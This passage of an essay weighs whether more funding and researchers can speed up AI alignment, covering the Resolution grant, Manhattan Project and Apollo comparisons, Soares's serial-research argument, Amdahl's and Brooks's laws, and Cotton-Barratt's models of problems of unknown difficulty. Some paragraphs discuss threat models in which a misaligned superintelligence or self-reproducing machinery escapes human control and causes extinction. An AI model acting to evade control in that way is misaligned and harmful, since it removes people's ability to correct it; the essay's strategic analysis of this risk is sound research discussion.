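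The closest thing to a large alignment project is Resolution, a charity launched in June 2026 that brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. In July the funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million, which its chief executive called its biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. The full grant is less than a fifth of what Los Alamos cost in 2008 dollars. In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also began looking for people to found other ambitious safety projects.

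### Would forty top scientists be enough?

Resolution's planned staff is about the size of the team that van Merwijk doubted in 2022. He imagined a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI researchers, starting only when leading scientists agree that AGI is a few months or years away and probably catastrophic without a special effort. He was sceptical that even 40 top scientists, highly motivated and well funded, could solve alignment in a few years. He based this on the rate of progress at the time and on his view that conceptual work is hard to divide among many people. He allowed that the problem might look different closer to the end.

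Van Merwijk thought two kinds of research had to come first. One would make the danger clearer, so that top scientists would want to join and agree on the problem to be solved. The other would narrow the possible approaches to one that a large team could develop quickly. Without the first, he thought, spending even very large sums would fail, because the people spending the money would not share an understanding of the problem.

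The first condition is closer to being met than it was in 2022. Senior researchers now leave good jobs to work on alignment, and OpenAI's chief scientist says publicly that no lab has solved it. The second condition is still far from being met. Resolution says it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each research agenda because it is unclear which of them, if any, will produce results.

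### Can a large programme find its own plan?

Supporters of a large project can answer that the Manhattan Project didn't wait for a single plan either. It made both uranium and plutonium because nobody was sure which it could produce in time, and it paid for several ways of enriching uranium.

The Manhattan Project even recovered from the failure of one of its main designs. In 1944, measurements at Los Alamos showed that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another. The laboratory dropped that design in July and moved most of its effort to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. It successfully tested an implosion bomb a year later. Much of the knowledge needed for that bomb did not exist when the project began. A smaller project might not have changed course so fast.

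Funding several methods didn't guarantee that the project would choose the best one. It abandoned centrifuges, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium. The reader who replied to van Merwijk thinks the project lacked only a clever idea for a better centrifuge, which would have produced a bomb a year earlier. The reader also thinks gaseous diffusion, another of the methods it funded, arrived too late to save any time. That seems too harsh, since diffusion plants supplied partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant in 1945. Still, the project missed its original deadline, because Germany surrendered two months before the first test.

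Resolution is making a similar bet by running several theoretical and experimental approaches at once. It also expects work on each approach to help the others, and argues that teams in separate organisations would exchange ideas too rarely if superintelligence is only a few years away.

Funding several approaches at once helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a project backs ten approaches, each with a 10% chance of working. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 65%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, for example that results from weaker models will hold for a superintelligence, and there is a 30% chance that the assumption is true. If each approach still has a 10% chance overall and they are otherwise independent, the probability that at least one works falls to about 29%. Funding a hundred approaches that rely on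 the same assumption would not raise it above 30%.

The project also has to recognise which approach has worked. Workers at Oak Ridge could measure how much uranium-235 each method produced, and the physicists who doubted implosion could see it tested in the desert. An alignment project might have no comparable test for methods meant for a superintelligence.

Energy research is a less encouraging precedent. Stine calculates that the US government spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on energy technology between 1974 and 2008, more than it spent on Apollo, but people generally consider the effort less successful than Apollo or the Manhattan Project. More intense spending might have helped, because the money was spread thinly across many technologies and, even at its peak, the effort took only a quarter as large a share of GDP as Apollo.

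But Stine points to two other differences that money alone would not remove. The energy programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it needed private companies to want its results, whereas the government itself was the customer for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Alignment resembles energy on both counts, at least while private companies build the most capable AI. If a government project found a method that made models safer but slower to develop, companies racing each other might not use it.

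### Is alignment becoming an engineering problem?

Another reply to van Merwijk is that alignment research has changed since 2022. Researchers now have capable models to experiment on, and a growing share of their work is building tools, running tests and fixing what fails. Hammond describes interpretability research as labour-intensive and short of computing power and access to large models. Resolution expects much of its work on automating research to be mundane engineering.

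If this is right, Apollo suggests that money could speed up the work a great deal. Dreier (2026) estimates in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, and that Artemis, the current American programme to return to the Moon, will have cost roughly $105 billion by the same point. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's decision to a landing, whereas Artemis began in 2017 and has not landed anyone. The comparison isn't exact, since Artemis has different hardware and aims, but it fits the idea that a larger budget helps engineers finish sooner when they know what to build.

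An inadequate method can still hold back engineering work. Hammond gives an example from 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Only about 1,000 of the explanations, or 0.3%, accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did. With more money, OpenAI could have applied the method to many more models, but the explanations would have been just as poor. Researchers have since improved on that method. Spending at Oak Ridge was different because electromagnetic separation already worked, so a larger plant produced more uranium.

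Some parts of alignment probably already work like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. More money can pay for more tests of deployed models, for secure data centres and for experiments that researchers have designed but can't afford to run. It's much less clear that money can buy the missing test for a superintelligence.

Resolution allows for this uncertainty by planning to raise at least ten times as much money if its first experiments with automated research go well. The Manhattan Project grew in a similar way, from a small committee in 1939 to full funding in December 1942, after calculations and the chain reaction in Chicago had shown that a bomb was possible. That caution delayed full funding by more than three years, which is about as long as Resolution thinks may be left to solve alignment.

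## Can more researchers make up for fewer years?

In 2022 Nate Soares argued that hiring more researchers can't make up for having fewer years to solve alignment, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. He concluded that speeding up AI in order to get more alignment research done is a bad trade.

### Soares's toy model

Soares imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can be divided among 180 people working for five years. He thinks a more realistic figure is 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job properly half the time (1,800 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 900). The other 100 researcher-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. People can work on all four at the same time, so the whole job takes at least 25 years.

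If AGI is 26 years away, researchers have one year to spare. Suppose a deal would get all 900 parallel researcher-years done but make AGI arrive two years sooner. Researchers would then have only 24 years for the four pieces that each take 25. When AGI arrived, they would have completed 996 of the 1,000 researcher-years (900 + 4 × 24), but alignment would still be unsolved. At $500,000 per researcher-year, the deal would provide $450 million worth of research, but that wouldn't make up for the missing year.

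The numbers are illustrative, and Soares says his real view is more complicated. The deal in his example is a "death sentence", as he calls it, only because AGI was due just after the 25-year limit. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the work would have been late anyway. Someone who thinks the longest chain of steps is equally likely to take any length of time up to 50 years should estimate that losing two years lowers the chance of finishing in time by 4 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but it doesn't make failure certain.

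### Which work has to happen in sequence?

Soares thinks the clearest case of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation. The clearest case of parallel work would be studying the first artificial mind, because with good enough tools for looking inside it, many people could each examine a different part of its thinking. He doubts researchers will get that far. Most current research falls in between. As a rule of thumb, he considers work more parallel the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave.

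His historical examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thinks such work needs somebody to withdraw for years and rethink the basic ideas. He also thinks fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns enough to see the problem and is young enough to find another way of looking at it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts that any number of people could fit them into five years.

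The examples only partly fit his argument. Einstein took eight years to get from the central idea of general relativity in 1907 to the final equations in 1915, and he relied on a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, for the geometry. Grothendieck did most of his rebuilding between the late 1950s and 1970. He had a busy seminar around him, and a senior colleague, Jean Dieudonné, helped write up the work. Neither man worked in isolation, and both took much less than 25 years. But three eight-year efforts, one after another, would still take 24 years. Quantum physics, which Soares also mentions, fits his account better. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg, aged 23, found the first full theory 25 years later.

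One reader thought new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, and couldn't think of one that anyone had sped up. Molecular biology may be an exception. Biologists went from the structure of DNA in 1953 to the complete genetic code in 1966, with help from physicists and chemists who had moved into the field.

Dates like these don't show how fast a field could have moved. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one tried purified penicillin on a seriously ill patient until 1941. Much of that delay came from how few people were working on penicillin, and more researchers might well have shortened it. Alignment's 25 years as a field are similarly weak evidence that the work has to be done in sequence, since very few people worked on it for most of that time.

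### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if four times as many skilled people finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, newcomers with enough vision to lead research start a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. He thought Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, for example, did little to speed up each other's programmes. Soares had tried several ways to get leading researchers to pursue one direction together, but none worked.

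He illustrates the worry with another toy model, in which every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. The field would finish 30 years after the first leader started, whether it had five leaders or 500. He acknowledges that real approaches would take different amounts of time, so each additional leader shortens the expected time a little.

Soares thinks the space of possible ideas is very large and that most people can make progress only where they have an intuition to follow, so he doesn't blame the researchers. Some readers blamed the field's habits. One complained that alignment researchers prefer inventing their own frameworks to building on existing ones, and get more approval online for doing so, whereas academic reviewers would make them build on earlier work. Another thought Soares's failures were unsurprising, because coordinating experts is a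 separate skill that few good researchers have.

A reader who had worked in academia guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same topic have between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 200 chance of making each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so probably none would match, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs, of which about 5 to 25 would match. If the guess is roughly right, stacking should become easier as the field grows, provided that well-matched researchers meet.

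Soares does think that assistants, support staff and the occasional like-minded colleague can make a leading researcher about twice as fast. That would cut 15 years from a 30-year programme, far more than the two years at stake in his earlier example. Extra people can therefore shorten even a serial programme, but once a researcher has this support, another hundred helpers would add very little.

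### How much labour can a project use at once?

Computer engineers met the same problem when they tried to speed up calculations by using many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and that this part seemed to be sequential. He thought engineers might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even after such cuts, and with unlimited processors for everything else, a computer would run only five to seven times as fast.

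His paper contains no equations, but engineers now write Amdahl's law as:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that has to be done in sequence and N is the number of processors, or people. If a project would take one person 100 years, ten of them sequential, then s is 0.1. Ten people would finish it in 19 years, a hundred in 10.9 years and a thousand in 10.1 years, so the last 900 people would save less than ten months.

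Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely run the same problem on a bigger computer. They run a more detailed simulation in the same time, and the sequential part stays about the same size. On three practical problems with sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, his laboratory's 1,024-processor machine achieved speedups of more than 1,000, where Amdahl's formula would allow roughly 110 to 200. This is encouraging for an alignment project that wants to test more models or follow more approaches in a given number of years, but it doesn't help one that must finish a fixed list of steps before a deadline, which is the situation Soares is worried about.

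Amdahl's formula also overestimates how much large teams speed up work, because it leaves out the work of coordinating them. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, described this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His rule, now called Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes experienced people away from their work. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from five to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

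In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the work planned for the first month takes two months. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them. After that month, at least seven person-months of work remain, and the five people have one month to do it. They also have to divide the work again and test it for longer, and Brooks concludes that they finish as late as if nobody had joined.

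Brooks's law is about projects with little time left. A month of training matters much less if the researcher stays for five years, so the law is a stronger argument against rushing to hire just before AGI than against hiring now.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) examined 201 open-source software projects with more than 100,000 developers and found that people in larger teams each produced less. Some earlier studies had found the opposite, but Gote and colleagues showed that careless selection of projects and measures can mistakenly produce that result. Findings like these can also depend on the tool used to extract the data. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three earlier studies of software development with four different extraction tools, and in one of the three the choice of tool changed the overall conclusion. Even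 if people in larger teams do each produce less, the team as a whole can still produce more. For example, if doubling a team makes each member 20% less productive, the team produces 60% more.

Economists usually model the rate of progress as proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a power of 3/4 for research across the whole economy. Four times as many researchers would therefore work 2.8 times as fast, and would need about 35% of the original time instead of 25%. By this rule, enough researchers can always meet a deadline. About 8.5 times as many would turn 25 years of work into five, which is impossible in Soares's toy model.

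The rule probably fails for very large increases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a growing workforce might divide up the easiest tasks first, so that each further addition helps less. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, goes further and puts a ceiling on useful labour:

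effective research effort = the smaller of (labour available, labour that current tools can put to use)

The tools he has in mind are anything that helps people or AI systems divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. An alignment project with tools and management for 500 researchers gains nothing from adding 500 more until it improves those tools and management. Improving them is also a research problem, with its own sequence of steps.

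Trammell sees two reasons for the ceiling in AI research. Part of a training run must be done in sequence, because each calculation uses the result of the one before, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run faster. Researchers must also learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work, which gets harder as their number grows.

Trammell's model doesn't clearly support Soares's view. Trammell believes that tools for dividing work have usually improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the ceiling did. If the same is true of alignment, hiring more researchers would help now, and the ceiling would matter later, perhaps when AI systems do most of the work.

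The ceiling could also slow the development of more capable AI. Trammell considers what happens once AI does all AI research. If the tools for dividing work improve as fast as the supply of research labour grows, progress accelerates as standard models predict. If they lag behind labour but still improve faster than technology in general, progress accelerates more slowly. If they improve more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Either of the last two outcomes would leave more calendar time for alignment. Soares's argument is most worrying if alignment still needs long serial steps and AI development needs few.

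### What many independent attempts can do

Soares's 30-year model leaves out luck, and several readers objected to this. If one approach might succeed after five years and another after 60, having many people try different approaches helps.

How much adding researchers helps depends on whether every approach takes some minimum time. The table gives the expected years until the first success under three assumptions. In each case, a single programme takes 30 years on average.

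| Independent programmes | Every programme takes exactly 30 years | 15 years of groundwork, then the same chance of success each year | The same chance of success each year from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 16.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 30 | 15.2 | 0.3 |

If success is purely a matter of luck, ten separate programmes finish as quickly as ten people whose work adds up perfectly. A hundred programmes would then solve alignment in under four months, which isn't believable, so there must be some minimum time. With that minimum, going from one programme to ten saves 13.5 years, and going from ten to a hundred saves little more than one year. These figures also assume that the programmes succeed or fail independently and that every one would eventually work.

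A more realistic assumption may be that most approaches will fail and nobody knows which ones. In that case, adding researchers makes it more likely that someone is working on an approach that will succeed, but it doesn't reduce the time that approach takes.

Programmes also differ in how much they achieve. One reader compared them to draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few results are far better than the rest. In the reader's simulation, the expected best result rose roughly in proportion to the number of draws. With an ordinary bell curve, going from 10 draws to 100 raises the expected best only from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If scientific success is heavy-tailed, as many people believe, trying many programmes looks attractive. The same reader accepted that Soares is still right if each attempt needs a minimum amount of time.

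Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended that the US Air Force run competing projects when the advance sought is large, it is unclear which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment seems to meet all three conditions. A small theoretical programme, for example, costs very little compared with training a leading model. But Nelson's strategy also involves learning from the early stages which projects deserve more money, and alignment researchers often can't agree on whether a programme is making progress.

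So it makes sense to hire more people to make independent attempts, which can bring the expected date of success forward by many years. But Soares's argument still holds if even the shortest path that works takes longer than the time available.

### What could shorten the longest chain?

Another reader pointed out that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which may be unusually serial. Engineering can go much faster when enough people work on it, as the Manhattan Project and penicillin production did during the Second World War. American companies made almost no penicillin in 1941, but they produced more than two million doses in time for the Normandy landings in June 1944.

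Someone on Soares's side replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to solve it. Once researchers know how, large numbers of engineers could build and test the solution in parallel. Both sides therefore agree that more people can speed up engineering, but disagree about how much of alignment is already engineering. Wartime examples also leave out big projects that failed. One reader listed several, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme of the 1980s, which spent heavily on a new kind of machine for AI and had little lasting effect.

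Adding engineers shortens the chain of remaining steps only if those steps are engineering. Better tools can shorten it in other cases, for example by replacing a long theoretical argument with a quick test. AI systems that think faster than people might finish the theoretical steps in less time.

It is also hard to tell in advance which steps have to be serial. A reader argued that putting serial work first makes sense only to the extent that people can identify it, and that they may learn which work matters from the results of parallel research. The reader later conceded that the argument for putting serial work first didn't strictly depend on identifying it, but thought the uncertainty still made the distinction less useful for choosing projects. That seems right. In 2016, someone could easily have named protein structure prediction as a biology problem that needed decades of conceptual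 work, but AlphaFold largely solved it with data and computing power by 2020.

Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how well AI research can be divided, and he suggests two ways to test it. One is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record how much they achieve in a fixed time. The other is to look back at past improvements to see which ones people could have found independently and which depended on each other. Researchers would learn more from these tests about improving models than about finding new concepts.

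### Are later years worth more?

Soares's toy model counts every year equally, but a year of research with a very capable AI model to study may be worth more than a year without one. One reader gave an example from interpretability. Small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits learn internal features that people can't understand, while larger networks trained on photographs learn many that people can understand. Researchers who studied only the small networks could have spent years without finding out that understandable features exist.

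If some research steps can't begin until better models exist, faster AI progress brings those steps forward as well as the deadline. This shortens the time needed to finish the longest chain of steps, because part of that time is spent waiting for models rather than ideas. One opponent of a moratorium on AI development argued similarly, warning that a pause would leave researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4.

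In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people see distant problems poorly, and that specific research done decades early could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The early research might address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, or somebody else might have done it anyway. Ord gives "serial depth", the need to do some work in sequence, as a reason to start sooner, but it is the factor he is least sure about. The business examples he knew called for a head start of a couple of years at most.

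People often call the period shortly before developers deploy the most dangerous models "crunch time". *Slowing AI* discusses how gaining time now trades off against gaining time then. One participant in the debate said that researchers break even if speeding up AI takes away a year now but adds half a year later, when time is worth twice as much. The same participant thought most current safety work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the danger.

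Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano as arguing that if developers hold back a useful technique, people will underestimate what AI can do, and progress will be slower now but faster later. If so, the time lost by releasing the technique might be regained later. Conjecture rejects this, arguing that AI progress is exponential, so a small speedup early on has large effects later, and that many researchers who each excuse a small speedup will together cause a big one.

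The point about many small pushes is sound, but the point about exponential growth is weaker than it looks. If a measure of capability doubles every year, a 10% improvement today brings every later level forward by about seven weeks. The time lost stays the same even though the gap in capability widens.

Soares accepts that research might go much faster once people have a misaligned mind to study. But he expects at most a few years between that point and disaster, because several groups will make the same discoveries, companies will publish or lose their secrets, and some people will talk themselves into going ahead. If he is right, more productive years can't make up for having so few of them if the remaining steps take 25 years, though they might if the steps take three.

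### Research that helps both safety and capability

Researchers sometimes defend work that makes AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more. Soares rejects most of these arguments. He thinks such work usually advances the parallel part of alignment, which could be done later, while using up irreplaceable serial time. Work that produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress can therefore be a bad trade. In 2022 he believed that a large percentage of the people at leading AI companies who justified capability research this way were doing more harm than good.

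He objects to only some of the alignment research that might speed up AI. He is much more positive about theoretical work on agency, partly because he considers it serial and partly because its researchers seem more likely to keep a dangerous discovery to themselves. He admits that unusual research of this kind could shorten timelines a lot if it shortens them at all, because perhaps nobody else is close to the same idea.

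The size of the trade matters as well as its direction. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, for alignment. It later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. One guess, in a comment on his defence of that work, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, is that a 2% to 5% rise in total AI investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. At that rate, losing the two years in Soares's example would take 50 to 100 such increases. Most safety projects have a far smaller effect on investment than ChatGPT did.

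The case against these projects is also weaker if additional researchers speed up AI development only slightly, because a safety researcher whose work happens to improve models then doesn't bring AGI much closer. Soares's conclusion holds only if extra effort speeds up AI development more than it speeds up alignment. That is plausible if companies can improve their models mainly with more computing power and many small experiments.

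The conclusion fails when the serial part of the work is short. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years, no chain of steps that must be done in order takes longer than five years, and AGI is nine years away. A field of 100 people would need ten years, so it would finish a year late. If a project supplied 300 researcher-years of progress but brought AGI forward by one year, the field could finish in seven years, a year before AGI, so refusing the trade would be a mistake.

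People who expect a gradual path think humans may not have to do all the research themselves. One of Soares's readers wrote that his argument was persuasive if success requires a complete theory of alignment, but less so if practical methods are good enough for the next generation of models, which can then help with the one after. Leike similarly plans to hand the research over to a trustworthy model. The longest series of steps that humans must do one after another would then end at the handover, and could take much less than 25 years.

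## What follows if nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Soares could calculate the effect of losing two years because he had made up both the total amount of work and the length of the longest chain. For alignment, nobody knows either figure even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute showed in a 2014 essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, how to estimate the chance that more research will succeed without such figures.

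### Equal chances for every doubling

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, which nobody knows in advance. People solve the problem once the resources they have put into it reach D, and they have no partial solution before then. He has in mind problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is hard too, but it repeats a known task, so people can estimate the cost fairly well.

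Someone who can't even guess the order of magnitude of D has no reason to think it is more likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years than between 100,000 and 200,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore gives every doubling the same probability, from a lower limit x, where a solution first becomes plausible, to an upper limit y. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. If there are ten doublings between x and y, each has a 10% chance of containing D, and a field that has worked through four of them had a 40% chance of succeeding by then. In general, for total work z:

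chance of success by z = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose that in 2001 someone thought alignment would take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, a range of four factors of ten. By Dearnaley's middle estimate, the field has now done about 10,000 researcher-years of work, which covers two of the four. The formula would have given a 50% chance of success by now.

Each doubling has the same chance of success but takes twice as much work as the one before. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years takes 1,000 more, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 takes 10,000 more. One extra researcher-year is therefore worth a tenth as much at 10,000 as it was at 1,000. Differentiating the formula gives the exact figure, where ln is the natural logarithm:

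chance of success from one more unit of work at z = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

This is the chance as someone would estimate it before any work began. Once people have spent z and failed, they know that D is larger than z. They can drop every possibility below z and share the probability among the doublings that remain:

chance of success from the next unit of work = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

chance of success from the next doubling = ln 2 ÷ ln(y/z)

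The lower limit no longer matters. After 10,000 researcher-years of work, an upper limit of 1,000,000 leaves about 6.6 doublings, so the next one has about a 15% chance of success. With an upper limit of 10,000,000, ten doublings remain and the chance is 10%. One more researcher-year has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of success in the first case and 1 in 69,000 in the second. The upper limit is little more than a guess, but raising it tenfold lowers the chance of success by only about a third.

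The model is meant for people who are very unsure. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that, before starting, they would have put no more than 30% on D lying in any single factor-of-ten range. The range from 100 to 1,000,000 passes, because each factor of ten gets 25%. Somebody who was sure from the start that alignment would take between 10,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years would fail and should model that knowledge directly.

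### A power law with no upper limit

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already used a similar model for a different question. They wanted to predict when AI researchers would clearly see how much work remained before AGI, which they compared to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway. They used a Pareto distribution, a power law with no upper limit. If people have spent z without success, the chance that they will still have failed when they reach some larger total t is:

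(z/t)^α

The larger α is, the faster the chance of continued failure shrinks. The next doubling of work has a 1 − 2^(−α) chance of solving the problem, however many doublings have already failed. The next unit of work has a chance of α/z, so the value of one more researcher-year falls as 1/z here too.

One argument for the Pareto distribution assumes that each unit of work has the same chance of success, as in the half-life of mathematical conjectures, but that nobody knows what that chance is. The longer people fail, the more likely it is that the chance is low. Averaging over the possible values of that chance produces a power law.

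If α is 0.23, the next doubling has about the same 15% chance of success as in the log-uniform model with an upper limit of 1,000,000, but the two models differ greatly further out. In the log-uniform model, somebody is certain to succeed by 1,000,000 researcher-years, so the estimate for the next doubling climbs to 100% once 500,000 have failed. The Pareto model leaves a chance of about one in three that even 1,000,000 will not be enough. That is more sensible, because anyone who had watched 500,000 researcher-years fail would surely raise the upper limit. The drawback of the Pareto model is that most people find it harder to choose α than to say how much work would almost certainly be enough.

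Fallenstein and Mennen also drew on Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. In its usual form, the rule corresponds roughly to an α of 1, or a 50% chance of success from each doubling. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of something unprecedented, because it assumes a 50% chance on the first try. It recommends starting with a lower figure based on similar cases or common sense, which for alignment means an α well below 1.

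MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced Fallenstein and Mennen's work, concluded that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median. Suppose people have worked on a problem for 25 years and their median estimate is that it will take another 25. Their chance of finishing in the next five years is 17% under a Pareto distribution with an α of 1, but about 2% under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten years.

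### What if the problem has no solution?

Both models assume that some amount of work would be enough. In a later essay on the value of research, Cotton-Barratt multiplies by the probability that people will ever succeed. Applied to the worked example, this gives the following chances of success from the next doubling:

| Probability that alignment is solvable | Upper limit of 1,000,000 | Upper limit of 10,000,000 |
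|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1% |

The probability in the left-hand column should fall as research continues without a solution. Someone who was 80% sure in 2001 that alignment was solvable, and expected a solution to take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, should now be 67% sure that it is solvable.

Some people think the right figure is close to zero. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a general AI. Those who share his suspicion point out that brilliant people have spent decades on impossible tasks. David Hilbert spent much of his later career trying to put mathematics on provably secure foundations, until Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that nobody could do it the way Hilbert wanted.

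They argue that controlling an AI requires a system that can detect the effects of the AI's actions, predict where they lead, compare them with what people need to survive, and correct them in time. But an AI that keeps learning will later run code and receive inputs that nobody can know today, and its effects will spread through a world too complicated to model. They conclude that no method could guarantee that the long-run chance of human extinction stays below a chosen limit.

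A stronger version of the argument is about machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. Some of its parts will happen to change their surroundings in ways that help parts like them last, and those parts will become more common even if no AI intends it. Computer hardware can survive temperatures and pressures that would kill a person. According to this argument, the machinery would eventually make the Earth unliveable for humans.

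Nobody has turned either version into an accepted proof. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can check how every possible program will behave, but developers need to check only the systems they choose to build. The guarantee in the argument has to cover every later version of the AI, indefinitely. Leike wants one model trustworthy enough to do alignment research, and Yudkowsky would accept one system that completes one task, so neither needs such a guarantee. The stronger version also assumes that nobody could stop the process, even with help from aligned AI systems far more capable than people. Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anyone about success in practice, but he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible in principle.

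The case for impossibility is a much better reason to avoid promising permanent safety than to put a figure near zero in the table. Its supporters also suggest spending a few million dollars looking for an impossibility proof, alongside the far larger sums spent looking for a solution. That seems worth the money, because a proof would be an excellent reason not to build the AI, even though it would count as a failure in Cotton-Barratt's model.

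### A field with many problems

Cotton-Barratt separately proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for a field containing many problems. Under this law, each doubling of total resources produces about the same benefit as the one before. The logarithm here describes actual progress in the field, rather than a belief about one problem as it did above.

Suppose a field has ten equally valuable problems that take 10 researcher-years each, ten that take 100, ten that take 1,000 and ten that take 10,000. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved 10 problems after 100 researcher-years, 20 after 1,100, 30 after 11,100 and all 40 after 111,100. Each batch of ten brings the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the last.

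The law assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. Researchers don't have to choose their problems well, though. Cotton-Barratt found roughly logarithmic returns whether they start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort, start with the easiest, or divide their effort equally among all of them.

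The law can fail early and late in a field's development. Early on, researchers solve nothing until they have done enough work to solve the easiest problem, but a logarithm implies an enormous return on the first hour. The law can also fail when few problems remain. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, whose researchers worked on all of them at once. Under the law, the value of an extra unit of work should have halved between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4 because the researchers were concentrating on the 20 or 40 problems left. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the prediction. He doubts that this matters much in practice, since real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

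Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites support for the law from data on drug approvals, quality of life and past research, and from experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the cost-effectiveness of the available projects follows a power law, each doubling of spending reduces the value of the next dollar by a fixed percentage. Logarithmic returns are the case where that percentage is 50%, but it can take other values. Open Philanthropy used a curve of this kind for grants by the charity evaluator GiveWell, with a reduction of about 23% per doubling. In a reply, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he was still drawn to the log-uniform model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought the power law might suit a funder better, because there could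 be a lot of mediocre research to pay for.

### Which version fits alignment?

The single-problem model fits alignment if researchers get little benefit until they have a complete solution. Yudkowsky sees alignment this way because an almost-aligned superintelligence could still kill everyone. The single-problem model also suits the question of when researchers will reach a definite end point, such as an AI they can trust to take over the research.

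The law for a whole field fits better if partial progress has value. Greenblatt's estimate that the risk depends heavily on effort suggests that better tests, monitoring and training might each remove some of the danger. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk falls as work increases, but if each doubling of total work removed a tenth of the remaining risk, one doubling would take a 20% risk down to 18%, and a hundredfold increase would take it down to about 10%.

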